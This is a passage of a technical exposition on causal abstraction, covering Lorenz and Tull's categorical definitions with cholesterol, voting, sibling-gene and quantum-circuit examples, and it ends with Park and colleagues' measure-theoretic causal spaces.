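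The low-level cholesterol model has 27 concrete do-interventions but eight abstract ones, one for each subset of {L, H, D}. The high-level model has 12 concrete and four abstract ones. Each exists in several versions, depending on which variables are outputs. Lorenz and Tull regard the abstract query as the essence of an intervention, because cutting a variable off from its causes is the same edit whatever value the variable then receives.

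### Downward and upward abstractions

To compare queries, one first has to match their inputs and outputs. Each high-level variable X gets a list π(X) of low-level variables and a surjective function τ_X from the values of π(X) to the values of X. A high-level query Q_H from X to Y and a low-level query Q_L from π(X) to π(Y) are consistent if

τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X.

In a *downward abstraction*, a functor π sends each high-level query to one low-level query that is consistent with it. The functions τ then form a natural transformation.

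In an *upward abstraction*, a map ω translates low-level queries into high-level ones, and each translated query must be consistent with its translation. Several low-level queries can have the same translation, and some can have none, but every high-level query must be the translation of at least one. An upward abstraction is also a natural transformation, although less directly. To show this, Lorenz and Tull insert an intermediate model with one query for each low-level query that ω translates, and they give each of these queries the answer that its translation has in the high-level model.

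The cholesterol model with equal effects, where the four risks are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, has both a downward and an upward abstraction. The downward abstraction sends do(T) to do(L,H) and requires a single equation between matrices. The upward abstraction sends both do(L=1, H=0) and do(L=0, H=1) to do(T=1).

A downward abstraction always yields an upward one. If the consistency equation holds for do(S), one can apply both sides to any low-level value s. The left side becomes the summarized result of do(π(S)=s), and the right side becomes the result of do(S=τ(s)). ω can therefore translate the first intervention into the second, and it reaches every high-level value because τ is surjective. In the example, the four equations for abstract queries yield 15 for concrete ones, one for each of the 15 interventions that Beckers and Halpern's ω translates. For finite models the argument also works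 in reverse, since two matrices are equal if all their corresponding rows are equal.

Both kinds compose, because one can join the squares of the two steps, as in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. In the upward case, the composite must also reach every high-level query, and it does, because each is the translation of some intermediate query, which is in turn the translation of some low-level query. The two steps must use the same list of queries for the intermediate model. If the first step covers only interventions and the second also covers counterfactuals, the guarantee for counterfactuals does not extend to the low-level model. The equations must also hold exactly. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate agreement to future work, so they have no counterpart to Rischel and Weichwald's error bound.

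### Earlier definitions as special cases

| Definition | Queries | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | a chosen list of interventions | upward |
| Constructive abstraction | do(S) for every set S of high-level variables | downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | several do(S) on the same individual | downward |
| Q-τ consistency | chosen counterfactual queries with fixed values | upward |

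Lorenz and Tull also cover two notions of abstraction from neural network research. One uses only interventions whose values the network produces, and the other allows a concept to be spread across many neurons.

For exact transformations, every query has all the model's inputs as its input and all the model's output variables as its output. A single function τ then summarizes the whole output, so clusters are unnecessary, and the consistency equation is the commuting square of Rubenstein and colleagues. Unlike the original, Lorenz and Tull's version accepts any replacement of mechanisms as an intervention, requires τ to be surjective, and lets ω leave interventions untranslated.

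It also drops the condition that ω preserve the order of interventions. Without that condition, ω can again translate "no intervention" into "set the sum to 0" when two variables always cancel. Lorenz and Tull exclude this in their version of strong abstraction by requiring "no intervention" to translate to itself. They also suggest replacing the order condition with a stronger one, which requires that translating a sequence of interventions give the same result as translating each one in turn. Every constructive abstraction satisfies this stronger condition.

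By the main theorem, a constructive abstraction is the same as a downward abstraction on the queries do(S), provided that π sends the inputs of the high-level model to those of the low-level model. To show that a constructive abstraction is a downward one, we map do(S) to do(π(S)). The definition of constructive abstraction guarantees consistency when the query outputs all the high-level output variables. For a query with fewer outputs, we discard the rest on both sides of the consistency equation. Each τ_X acts only on its own cluster, so discarding X after applying τ_X is the same as discarding the cluster, and the equation still holds.

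In a downward abstraction, the lists π(X) are separate clusters, although the definition does not require them to be disjoint. One high-level query intervenes on every non-input variable at once, and π must send it to a low-level do-query whose inputs include all the lists π(X) for these variables. A do-query has only one input for each variable, so no variable can be in two lists. The only low-level do-query with the right inputs and outputs for do(S) is do(π(S)), so consistency is exactly the condition for a constructive abstraction.

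Here the form of the queries implies that clusters are separate, a condition Beckers and Halpern had to impose. In their energy example, both energies depend on mass, so a query that sets both energies would need two separate inputs for mass, which no do-query has.

### Counterfactual queries

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to the same individual under different circumstances. To compute one in a structural causal model, one runs several copies of the equations with the same background values but different interventions. For two low-level interventions i and j, the probability that a patient would fall ill under both is

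Σ_u P(u) · [D = 1 under i and u] · [D = 1 under j and u],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. A *counterfactual abstraction* is a downward abstraction on queries of this kind. It replaces each do(S) in the query with do(π(S)) and keeps the shared background.

In the cholesterol model with equal effects, do(L=1, H=0) and do(L=0, H=1) both translate to do(T=1). In the high-level model, a patient therefore has the same outcome under both interventions, and the probability that the patient falls ill under both is 0.4. In the low-level model, this probability is also 0.4 if a single background number determines who falls ill, but it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if independent background factors govern the responses to the two interventions. These two versions of the low-level model have the same interventional distributions, so both have a constructive abstraction, but only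 the version with a single number has a counterfactual one. Beckers and Halpern's requirement of agreement in every context also distinguishes the two versions, but it needs a map between background values. Counterfactual abstraction doesn't need this map because it compares only the distributions of outcomes.

The idea comes from Xia and Bareinboim, who stated it for concrete queries. Because researchers almost never know the true mechanisms, Xia and Bareinboim require agreement only on a chosen list of queries Q, a condition they call *Q-τ consistency*. Lorenz and Tull show that this condition is an upward abstraction onto Q. In one of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a food scientist studying body mass index replaces the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Even if Q contains only the effect of setting calories to a certain value, all combinations of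 nutrients with that many calories must have the same effect.

### Ninety-nine voters

In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, A₁ and A₂. Each of 99 voters has a vote X_i, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and depends on the advertisements and a background value U_i. T is the total number of yes votes. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33. G₁, G₂ and G₃ count the yes votes in each group, and T′ is 1 if G₁ + G₂ + G₃ is more than 49 and 0 otherwise. The functions τ add up the votes in each group, map T to 1 if it is above 49 and to 0 otherwise, and leave the advertisements and background values unchanged.

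This is a constructive abstraction because the mechanism for each G gives the same number as running the 33 voters' mechanisms and adding up the votes, and because comparing the sum of the three group totals with 49 gives the same result as comparing the sum of all 99 votes with 49.

An intervention on G₁ corresponds, in the low-level model, to removing the boxes for voters 1 to 33 and taking their votes as inputs. Suppose an experimenter makes 20 of them vote yes, and the background values lead to 14 yes votes in the second group and 17 in the third. In the low-level model, T is 51, which τ maps to 1. In the high-level model, G₁ is 20 and the sum is again 51, so T′ is also 1. The result is the same whichever 20 voters the experimenter chose. The 33 votes have about 8.6 billion possible settings, which τ reduces to 34 totals.

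Lorenz and Tull check all settings at once by rewriting the diagram, starting from the high-level model:

1. Replace the boxes for G₂ and G₃ with the boxes for the individual voters, followed by addition.
2. Move each addition past the dot where its wire splits into an output and an input to T′. This is possible because addition is deterministic.
3. Replace the box for T′ with the box for T, followed by the comparison with 49.

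The result is the low-level diagram followed by τ, as consistency requires.

When Beckers and Halpern introduced the example as an exact transformation, they allowed interventions only on the advertisements. They were unsure how to translate an intervention on a single voter, such as setting X₃ to 1. Intervening on whole groups avoids the question. Under Lorenz and Tull's wider notion of intervention, single-voter interventions can also be translated, in this case by replacing the mechanism of G₁ with one that adds 1 to the other 32 votes.

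Beckers and Halpern also assumed that members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. Any three groups of 33 would pass, even alphabetical ones, because the high-level model keeps all 99 background values as inputs. That model has fewer variables to intervene on, but predicting a group's total requires as much background information as it does in the low-level model.

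### Total cholesterol with a choice of queries

For the original cholesterol model, where LDL and HDL have different effects, there are four equations to check:

| High-level query | Low-level query | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | no intervention | yes |
| do(T) | do(L,H) | no: risks of 0.6 and 0.2 against 0.4 |
| do(D) | do(D) | yes |
| do(T,D) | do(L,H,D) | yes |

If the modeller removes do(T) from the list, the T → D model is a downward abstraction for the other three queries. But this also removes do(T=0) and do(T=2), which the model predicts correctly. To keep them, the modeller must use concrete queries and an upward abstraction, which is again the exact transformation with the mixed settings excluded. Lorenz and Tull consider downward abstraction more fundamental and suspect that researchers favor the upward kind because they are unfamiliar with open models. The upward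 kind is useful in the cholesterol example because the high-level model is right for some values and wrong for others.

Their wider notion of intervention changes the result more. For example, a program might raise LDL alone in half of the patients and HDL alone in the other half. This changes the mechanisms so that L is a fair coin flip and H = 1 − L. Total cholesterol is then always 1, and the risk is 0.4, as the high-level model predicts for do(T=1). An upward abstraction can therefore translate this program into do(T=1). If the low-level list also contains "no intervention", do(L=0, H=0) and do(L=1, H=1), and includes all four interventions both with and without each setting of D, the translations cover all 12 high-level do-interventions.

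The T → D model is then a strong abstraction by Lorenz and Tull's definition, although no model on T and D is one by Beckers and Halpern's. The results differ because Lorenz and Tull let the modeller choose both ω and the low-level interventions. The program plays the role of the intervention kernel in FinMod and has the same limitation, which is that the figure of 0.4 is wrong for any individual patient. A reader cannot tell this from the word "strong" without also seeing the list of interventions.

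When the two kinds of cholesterol have equal effects, general interventions give do(L=0) the high-level counterpart it lacked under the τ-based definitions. This counterpart replaces the mechanism of T with one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predicted risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is also the low-level risk. The same method works for the other interventions on one kind of cholesterol, so all 27 low-level do-interventions have a translation.

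### Quantum circuits

The definition of a downward abstraction applies to quantum processes as well as to matrices of probabilities. One can compose quantum processes, place them side by side and discard them, but not copy them, because no physical process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Lorenz and Tull use a category whose objects combine a quantum system with a finite set. Its arrows include quantum gates, measurements and ordinary stochastic matrices. Quantum circuits and finite causal models are both models in this category, so one can ask whether a causal model abstracts a circuit. The hope is to use causal models to explain trained quantum circuits, as researchers do with neural networks.

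Such a circuit encodes a classical input in the state of some qubits, applies gates to them and measures the result. Do-queries do not carry over directly, because they copy a variable's value to each of its effects and quantum states cannot in general be copied. Lorenz and Tull define two replacements. An *opening* query cuts the circuit at certain wires and accepts any quantum state there as an input. An *interchange* query inserts the state that the circuit produces at those wires from a different classical input. Interchange queries are easier to test, but they are defined only for sets of variables with no causal path between them.

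One of their examples is an imagined circuit that guesses where someone took a photo. The proposed explanation is that it identifies the weather and the type of road, infers the country from these, and guesses the location. An interchange query tests this by running the circuit on one photo with the state of the "road" qubits taken from another. The output should match that of a classical model that takes the road type from the second photo and the weather from the first. An opening query also requires a measurement that assigns a road type to every state of those qubits, including states that no photo produces, and the outputs must still match.

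A smaller circuit shows how much the two conditions can differ. One input bit sets a qubit to state 0 or 1, and another controls whether a *Hadamard gate* acts on the qubit before the final measurement. The output equals the first bit without the gate and is a fair coin flip with it. A classical variable equal to the first bit explains this behavior and satisfies the interchange condition. But the qubit has other states, including one for which the output is a fair coin flip without the gate and always 0 with it. The opening condition requires a single measurement whose result can replace the qubit in both settings for every state, which quantum mechanics rules out. The classical explanation is therefore correct for every input the circuit can receive, but not for every state of the qubit.

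Abstraction could also show that a quantum model is unnecessary. Some psychologists use quantum models to explain why people's answers to two questions depend on which is asked first. If a classical model gives the same distribution of answers as the quantum model for each order, the quantum model is not needed to explain the data.

Lorenz and Tull describe this work as first steps. They define the queries and derive the consistency conditions for their examples, but they do not apply them to a trained circuit or prove that any useful class of circuits has classical abstractions. They do not know which queries give good explanations, and they warn that forcing a circuit to satisfy the conditions may remove the quantum effects that make it useful. Practical circuits usually have continuous inputs and report averages over many measurements, which the finite definitions do not cover. The circuits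 also need not be causal models, and most quantum causal models do not yet fit the framework because they are defined using maps that act on other processes.

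## Matching every mechanism and not only every intervention

A high-level model can predict the result of every do-intervention even if its mechanisms do not correspond to separate parts of the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull therefore define a stronger relation, *component-level abstraction*, which compares the models box by box. A functor replaces each high-level mechanism with a diagram of low-level mechanisms, and a consistency square must commute for each replacement. Replacing every box in the diagram of a high-level query must also give the diagram of the matching low-level query, not just a diagram that evaluates to the same matrix.

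### Replacing a box with an equivalent diagram

In the *strict* case, τ leaves all values unchanged, so each high-level box must equal the low-level diagram that replaces it. An example is replacing the photosynthesis box with the two reactions inside it.

Lorenz and Tull's main example is the refinement of a causal Bayesian network into a structural causal model. In the cholesterol network, two boxes can replace the box d. The first draws a background number from 1 to 10, and the second compares that number with the risk at (L,H). Together they have the same matrix as d, so all do-queries on L, H and D have the same answers as before.

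A network usually has many refinements. Another refinement draws a separate number for each setting of L and H. The two structural models imply different answers to counterfactual questions, but both are strict refinements of the network because the list of queries contains no counterfactuals.

With a shorter list of queries, models that refine the same high-level model can differ even in the direction of causation. If the only query is the joint distribution of T and D, the high-level model can be a single box that outputs both variables, and T → D and D → T each refine it. This is the usual sense in which a graph with probabilities is "a causal model of" a distribution.

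### From mechanisms to interventions

A *mechanism-level abstraction* is a constructive abstraction that extends to the mechanisms. Let ι(x) be the low-level diagram that replaces the high-level box x for a variable X. Its inputs are the clusters of X's parents and its output is the cluster of X. There are two conditions:

- for every box x, τ_X ∘ ι(x) = x ∘ τ_Pa(X), where ι(x) stands for the matrix of the diagram;
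- for every set S of high-level variables, replacing the boxes in the diagram of do(S) gives the diagram of do(π(S)), where π(S) is the set of low-level variables in the clusters of S.

The total cholesterol model meets both conditions if LDL and HDL have equal effects.

These conditions are enough to prove that the models agree on all do-queries, as a constructive abstraction requires. Because τ is deterministic, the squares for single boxes extend to whole diagrams, as in Englberger and Dhami's definition. For the diagram of do(S), this gives

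τ ∘ ι(diagram of do(S)) = (diagram of do(S)) ∘ τ.

By the second condition, the diagram on the left is that of do(π(S)). The equation is therefore the consistency square for do(S).

### Which clusters allow it

The converse does not always hold, and Lorenz and Tull prove exactly when it does. For a high-level variable X, let α(X) be the set of low-level variables from which a directed path leads to X's cluster without passing through the clusters of X's parents. This set contains the cluster itself and any other variables that help to produce it. A constructive abstraction is mechanism-level if and only if α(X) and α(Y) share no variables whenever X and Y are different. Lorenz and Tull call such clusters *extra-simple*.

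The reason is that a query's diagram uses each low-level box at most once. To find ι(x), one opens the low-level model at the clusters of X's parents and keeps only X's cluster as output. The resulting diagram contains the boxes of the variables in α(X), and its square commutes because the abstraction is constructive. Joining the diagrams for X and Y repeats the box of any variable in both α(X) and α(Y), but repeats no box if these sets do not overlap. Only one diagram without repetitions or superfluous boxes has the right inputs and outputs, so the joined diagram must then be that of the low-level query.

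The condition depends on which laws one may use to rewrite diagrams:

| Laws for the boxes | Condition on the clusters |
|---|---|
| every box is deterministic | α(X) contains no variable from the cluster of another variable Y |
| discarding a box's output is the same as discarding its inputs | α(X) and α(Y) do not overlap |
| neither law | α(X) and α(Y) do not overlap, and every variable in the cluster of a non-input parent has a path to the child's cluster |

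Lorenz and Tull consider the second row the natural choice for most causal models, and the first for deterministic ones such as neural networks. Clusters that meet the condition in the first row are called *simple*.

Under the laws in the second row, checking each intervention is unnecessary. If ι sends the diagram of the whole high-level model, before any intervention, to a low-level diagram without repeated boxes, and matches inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, then the diagrams for all interventions match too. An intervention only removes boxes, so it cannot introduce a repetition. Mechanism-level abstraction can therefore be defined without mentioning interventions, although it guarantees agreement on all do-interventions.

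### A variable that belongs to no cluster

Clusters most often fail the condition because a low-level variable outside all of them influences several. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, W determines Z, and Z determines both X and Y. The high-level model omits Z and computes X and Y directly from W. For instance, Z and X could both equal W, and Y could equal 1 − W. The two models agree on every do-intervention, but Z is in both α(X) and α(Y). The low-level diagram computes Z once and copies it, while the assembled diagram computes it twice. Because Z is deterministic, both computations give the same value, and the clusters are simple. Whether the abstraction counts as mechanism-level depends on whether the laws for diagrams include determinism.

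If Z were random, say equal to W with probability 0.9, X would still always equal 1 − Y in the low-level model. With two separate draws of Z, X would equal 1 − Y only 82% of the time. The high-level model would then not even be a constructive abstraction.

A random variable can be shared without spoiling a constructive abstraction if τ removes all trace of the sharing. Suppose two siblings each have an LDL and an HDL level. Each sibling's own diet determines how many of the two levels are high: none, one or both, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If it is one, a gene that the siblings share determines which. The gene has two equally common variants:

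| Gene variant | Neither high | LDL only | HDL only | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The high-level model has one variable for each sibling's total cholesterol and no arrows. Under either variant, the totals 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the two totals are independent. Setting one sibling's levels does not affect the other's. The high-level model is therefore a constructive abstraction.

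This abstraction is not mechanism-level, because the gene helps to produce both clusters. Each high-level box has a suitable low-level diagram, and both squares commute, but joining the two diagrams gives each sibling a separate gene. The probability that both siblings have high LDL is then 1/4, whereas in the actual low-level model it is ½ × (3/4)² + ½ × (1/4)² ≈ 0.31. Adding LDL and HDL together hides this difference.

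A modeller could satisfy the stronger condition by adding the gene to the high-level model, with an arrow to each total. But these arrows would have no effect on the totals, so the larger model would make the same predictions about cholesterol as the smaller one.

### A path that bypasses the parents

Clusters can also fail to be simple. Suppose the high-level model contains the gene and one sibling's total, with no arrow between them. It correctly predicts that changing the gene has no effect on the total. However, the low-level gene has a path to the cluster {LDL, HDL} that does not pass through the cluster of any parent, because the gene is not a parent of the total.

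The diagram for the total then must contain its own box for the gene. If an experimenter sets the gene to variant A, that box still draws a variant at random, so the variant in the output can differ from the one that acts on cholesterol. If the gene is an input of the model, it has no box, and no low-level diagram can produce the two cholesterol levels without being given a variant. Lorenz and Tull give a similar example in which the diagram needed for one mechanism does not exist.

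### Correcting Englberger and Dhami's definition

The definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* replaces a list of queries with the diagrams in which each box appears at most once. Englberger and Dhami state that only one such diagram goes from any set of variables A to any set B, and that it represents the distribution of B under do(A).

Lorenz and Tull show that this is false even for the graph L → D. One diagram from L to D runs the disease mechanism on the given LDL level. Another discards the given level, draws a new one from L's mechanism, and runs the disease mechanism on that. In the cholesterol model, the first diagram gives a risk of 0.15 or 0.65, depending on the input, and the second always gives 0.4. Both diagrams use each box at most once, but only the first represents do(L).

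The correction is to keep only the diagrams that represent do-queries, which are unique and contain no superfluous boxes. These diagrams do not form a category, because chaining two of them can give a diagram that represents no query. For example, feeding the LDL level under do(D) into do(L) with output D gives a diagram that discards the disease status it receives and returns a new one. The diagrams of do-queries therefore have to be treated as a list, and ι must send each high-level diagram on the list to the matching low-level one. Together with the squares for the mechanisms, this condition is the definition of a mechanism-level abstraction, except that Englberger and Dhami do not explicitly require τ to be surjective.

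Their main theorem equates this definition with agreement on all interventional distributions. One direction still holds, since the models agree if the squares commute and ι respects the queries. They argue for the other direction by sending each high-level diagram to its supposedly unique counterpart and inferring that this assignment respects composition, but that inference fails even after the correction. Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample by removing W from the model with W, X, Y and Z and fixing Z at a single value. The high-level model has two separate constants, X and Y, and agrees with the low-level model on every intervention, but ι would have to use the box for Z twice.

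Adding the law for deterministic boxes would admit this example. It would not remove the sibling counterexample, because the siblings' shared gene is random. Another result in Englberger and Dhami's paper rules out deleting a common cause, so it excludes the high-level graphs in both examples, although the main theorem would admit the models. The corrected theorem is that a model fits the definition if it agrees on all interventions and its clusters are extra-simple.

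### What the stronger condition is good for

A constructive abstraction is enough to predict the effects of do-interventions on high-level variables. The additional condition concerns only the low-level graph and changes none of these predictions, so the gene gives a doctor who wants to know the siblings' totals no reason to reject the two-variable model.

The gene matters when someone intervenes inside the clusters. Suppose a drug sets LDL to 0 in both siblings and leaves HDL unchanged. Each sibling then has a total of 1 with probability 0.5. If the totals came from separate mechanisms, as in the high-level model, both siblings would have a total of 1 with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.31, because the same gene makes high HDL more or less likely in both. With extra-simple clusters, no low-level mechanism contributes to two high-level ones, so changes inside a cluster cannot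 create this kind of dependence.

This matters for claims about how a system produces its results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the search for intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a black-box model's details. If "faithful" means that each step of the algorithm takes place in its own part of the network, correct predictions for do-interventions are not enough to show that an algorithm is faithful.

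Besides matching diagrams, one can support such claims by testing more interventions. Testing the drug, for example, would have revealed the shared gene. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory of causal abstraction to interventions that turn old mechanisms into new ones in arbitrary ways. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats the mechanisms themselves as variables and defines *mechanized abstractions*, which translate interventions on low-level mechanisms into interventions on high-level ones. It also defines an approximate version, based on the mean squared error over a fixed distribution of low-level interventions. Mechanism-level abstraction does not come in degrees, because two sets of variables either overlap or do not.

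This makes the condition strict for densely connected systems, where every arrow counts, however little it matters. Suppose every neuron in a network feeds every neuron in the next layer, and the high-level model is input → X → output. If X's cluster is half of a hidden layer, the input can also reach the output through the other half. The clusters are then not even simple, although τ may remove every difference the other half makes to the output.

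Lorenz and Tull report that Beckers and Halpern's main examples of constructive abstraction are mechanism-level, including the one with 99 voters, whose clusters are extra-simple. But textbook examples tend to have tidy clusters, so they are weak evidence about trained networks or scientific models. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most practical examples of constructive abstraction are mechanism-level, and whether every good one should be.

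## Causal spaces: interventions as probability kernels without equations

The categorical definitions start from a model made of mechanisms and derive the effects of interventions by editing its diagram. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) starts from the effects instead. It defines a *causal space* as a probability space with a kernel for each set of variables, which gives the effect of intervening on that set. A causal space contains no equations, graphs or mechanisms. The definition follows the example of Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability, which specify what counts as a probability distribution but not what process produces it.

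### Events, products and kernels

Without HDL, the model in the cholesterol example has two variables, LDL (L) and heart disease (D). The set of outcomes, Ω, contains the four pairs (l,d). It is a *product space*, because each outcome consists of one value for each variable.

An event is a set of outcomes. For example, "ill" is the set {(0,1), (1,1)}. The events that have a probability form a *σ-algebra* (sigma-algebra), written ℋ. It contains Ω, and it also contains the complement of each of its events and the union of any sequence of its events. With four outcomes, all 16 sets of outcomes can be events. For real-valued variables, ℋ usually has to exclude some sets, because no consistent notion of length covers every set of real numbers.

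For a set S of variables, ℋ_S contains the events that depend only on S. For example, ℋ_L consists of "low LDL", "high LDL", the certain event Ω and the impossible event ∅. The *causal kernel* K_S is a Markov kernel from settings of S to distributions over all the variables, including those in S. K_S(ω, A) is the probability of the event A after an experimenter sets the variables in S to their values in the outcome ω.

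### The two axioms

A causal space is a tuple (Ω, ℋ, P, K), where P is the distribution without any intervention and K contains a kernel K_S for every set S of variables. There are two axioms:

- K_∅(ω, A) = P(A) for every event A;
- K_S(ω, A ∩ B) = 1_A(ω) K_S(ω, B) for every A in ℋ_S and every event B.

Here 1_A(ω) is 1 if ω belongs to A and 0 otherwise. By the first axiom, intervening on nothing gives the observed distribution. By the second, intervened variables keep the values they were given. After do(L=1), "high LDL and ill" is as likely as "ill", and "low LDL and ill" has probability 0. For L and D, the toy model gives these kernels:

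| | L=0, D=0 | L=0, D=1 | L=1, D=0 | L=1, D=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| K_L(0, ·) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| K_L(1, ·) | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| K_D(0, ·) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| K_D(1, ·) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

To intervene, one chooses a set U of variables and any distribution Q over their values. The new distribution is

P^do(U,Q)(A) = ∫ Q(dω) K_U(ω, A).

For finite variables, this is an average of the rows of K_U, weighted by Q. If everyone took the drug that works in 80% of people with high LDL, 10% of the population would still have high LDL, and the risk of disease would be 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.20. A do-intervention is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on one setting. With HDL back in the model, Q could also assign half the patients to (1,0) and half to (0,1), so that a single intervention gives them all a total cholesterol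 of 1.

The intervention also changes the kernels. A later intervention overrides the earlier one on any variables they share, and the rest of U keeps the distribution that Q gave it. Park and colleagues prove that the result is again a causal space.

Causal spaces require a product space because asking whether one event affects another makes sense only if the events concern separate variables. For example, if someone loads a die so that it always lands on six, the probability of a five falls to 0, but this follows from logic rather than cause and effect.

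### Seven numbers instead of three

The axioms leave seven free numbers in the table. P has four entries that sum to 1, so three are free. Once an intervention fixes L, only the risk of disease is free, which adds one number for low LDL and one for high LDL. Interventions on D add two more. The network L → D has only three free numbers: the share of people with high LDL and the two risks of disease. Its mechanism for D determines both K_L and the observed risks, and K_D repeats the observed share with high LDL.

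The axioms leave 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ free parameters for n binary variables. For the three variables L, H and D, that is 37, compared with six in the cholesterol network.

The modeller specifies every distribution directly, so each intervention has exactly one result and there are no equations to solve. But no axiom connects the results of different interventions. In the cholesterol network, the risk under do(L=1) is 0.65 because the same disease mechanism gives 0.6 with low HDL and 0.7 with high HDL. In a causal space, the risk under do(L=1) could be 0.1 while the risks under do(L=1, H=0) and do(L=1, H=1) stayed at 0.6 and 0.7. Trials that set both kinds of cholesterol would then give researchers no information about a drug that changes only LDL.

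### Dormant effects and sources

A set U has an *active* causal effect on an event A if K_U(ω, A) differs from P(A) for some setting of U. It has *no* causal effect on A if it never matters whether an intervention includes U:

K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∖U}(ω, A) for every set S and every outcome ω.

If neither holds, the effect is *dormant*. Intervening on U alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, but adding U to some other intervention changes it.

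Suppose a drug raises the risk of a disease from 0.2 to 0.4 in people with one gene variant and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 in people with another. If the variants are equally common, the overall risk is 0.3 whether everyone takes the drug or nobody does. The drug's effect is dormant, but it would become active if an experimenter could give everyone the same variant. If the model omits the gene, the drug has no causal effect at all by this definition. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that whether an effect is dormant or absent always depends on which variables the model includes, whereas whether it is active does not.

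U is a *source* of A if intervening on U and conditioning on U give the same probability for A. In the table, L is a source of D, since the risks are 0.15 and 0.65 either way. D is not a source of L, because disease is evidence of high LDL but does not cause it. Park and colleagues give a continuous example in which altitude is a source of temperature. Whether a location's altitude is set to e metres or observed to be e metres, its temperature in °C is Gaussian with mean (1200 − e)/20 and variance 1/4. Temperature is not a source of altitude, because observing that a location is warm makes a low altitude more likely, but heating the location does not change its altitude.

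After any intervention on U, U is a source of every event. This is why randomized trials work. Once experimenters assign the treatment, they can measure its effect by comparing treated and untreated people.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* draws a similar distinction for independence. Two events are *causally independent* on U if they are independent after every do-intervention on U. In the full cholesterol model, L and H are causally independent on D, even though they are dependent among people with heart disease.

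### Hidden causes, cycles and continuous time

Every acyclic structural causal model determines exactly one causal space. P is the model's distribution without intervention, and K_S contains its distributions under do-interventions on S. The causal space omits the model's counterfactual information, such as whether one background number or several determine who falls ill.

Park and colleagues give three examples to show that causal spaces can represent systems that structural models handle badly. One is the correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks, neither of which causes the other. A causal space needs only these two variables: P makes them dependent, and the kernel for intervening on either one leaves the other's distribution unchanged. A structural model with independent background factors would need to add the weather, then perhaps the economy, and so on. However, many structural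 models allow one background factor to influence several variables, and these can also represent this case with two variables.

The advantage is clearer for cycles, where equations may not determine a distribution. For example, X = Y and Y = X have infinitely many solutions, while X = Y and Y = X + 1 have none. In the rice market example, more rice normally means a lower price. If the government holds the supply at 3 million tonnes, the price settles around 4,500 won per kilogram. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won, farmers respond by producing around 4 million tonnes. Each variable affects the other, and two kernels represent the two responses. But the observed distribution is a separate input, so the model does not derive the ordinary market price from these responses, which an economist might want it to do.

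Brownian motion is the continuous-time example. It is a random path that starts at 0 and whose change between times s and t is Gaussian with variance t − s. Setting the path to 0 at time 1 makes it jump to 0 and continue from there, but doesn't affect its past, so the variance at time ½ is still ½. Observing that the path is at 0 at time 1 instead reduces the variance at time ½ to ¼, because paths far from 0 at time ½ are less likely to be back at 0 by time 1. Structural equations compute each variable from its direct causes, but here no earlier moment is a direct cause, since another moment always lies in between.

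### Are the axioms too permissive?

In a structural model, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. This property, called *composition*, limits the possible effects of an intervention. In the table, 32.5% of people have high LDL and are ill. They would stay ill under do(L=1), so the risk under do(L=1) is at least 0.325. Another 17.5% have high LDL and are healthy. They would stay healthy, so the risk is at most 0.825. These limits hold even if hidden factors influence both variables. But in a causal space with the same P, the risk under do(L=1) can be anything from 0 to 1.

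Such limits are easy to cross by accident. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park and colleagues illustrate dormant effects with three binary variables. After the first is set to 0, the other two are both 0 with probability 1/4. In a structural model whose equations have a unique solution under every intervention, setting the second to 0 as well would not change these cases, so the third would be 0 with probability at least 1/4. The kernel in the example gives 1/8, so no such model could produce this causal space.

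In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues argue that composition should not hold in general, but the version they consider is for distributions. It requires that intervening on X₁ alone have the same result as intervening on both X₁ and X₂, if the joint intervention gives the pair the distribution it would have had after intervening on X₁ alone. This fails if X₂ is correlated with some X₃ and both affect an outcome Y, because drawing X₂ afresh breaks the correlation and can change Y. The argument is correct, but composition for individual cases still holds in that example, so the example is no reason to give up the limits on the risk. A better argument against composition would be that real interventions have side effects. For example, people forced to buy travel insurance may behave differently from people who chose to buy it.

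Their broader reply is that they deliberately separate observed and interventional distributions so that the axioms avoid assumptions about how a system works. They concede that causal spaces "cannot compete in terms of interpretability" and that existing frameworks better express the assumptions researchers need to infer effects from observational data. In the talk slides *Causal Spaces*, Park, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) describe structural models as tools for specifying a causal space, much as a linear model specifies a probability distribution. On this view, shared mechanisms are an extra assumption that a modeller can add. That is reasonable for a general foundation, but any result that depends on shared mechanisms has to state that assumption separately.

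Other work also treats interventional distributions as basic. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) describes a causal model in general as a family of statistical models, one for each intervention. *Axiomatization of interventional probability distributions* (Sadeghi and Soo, 2025) gives axioms for such families that require no structural model and use only interventions on single variables. A causal space, by contrast, requires a kernel for every set of variables, including sets that nobody can intervene on.

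### Counterfactuals and the effects of single outcomes

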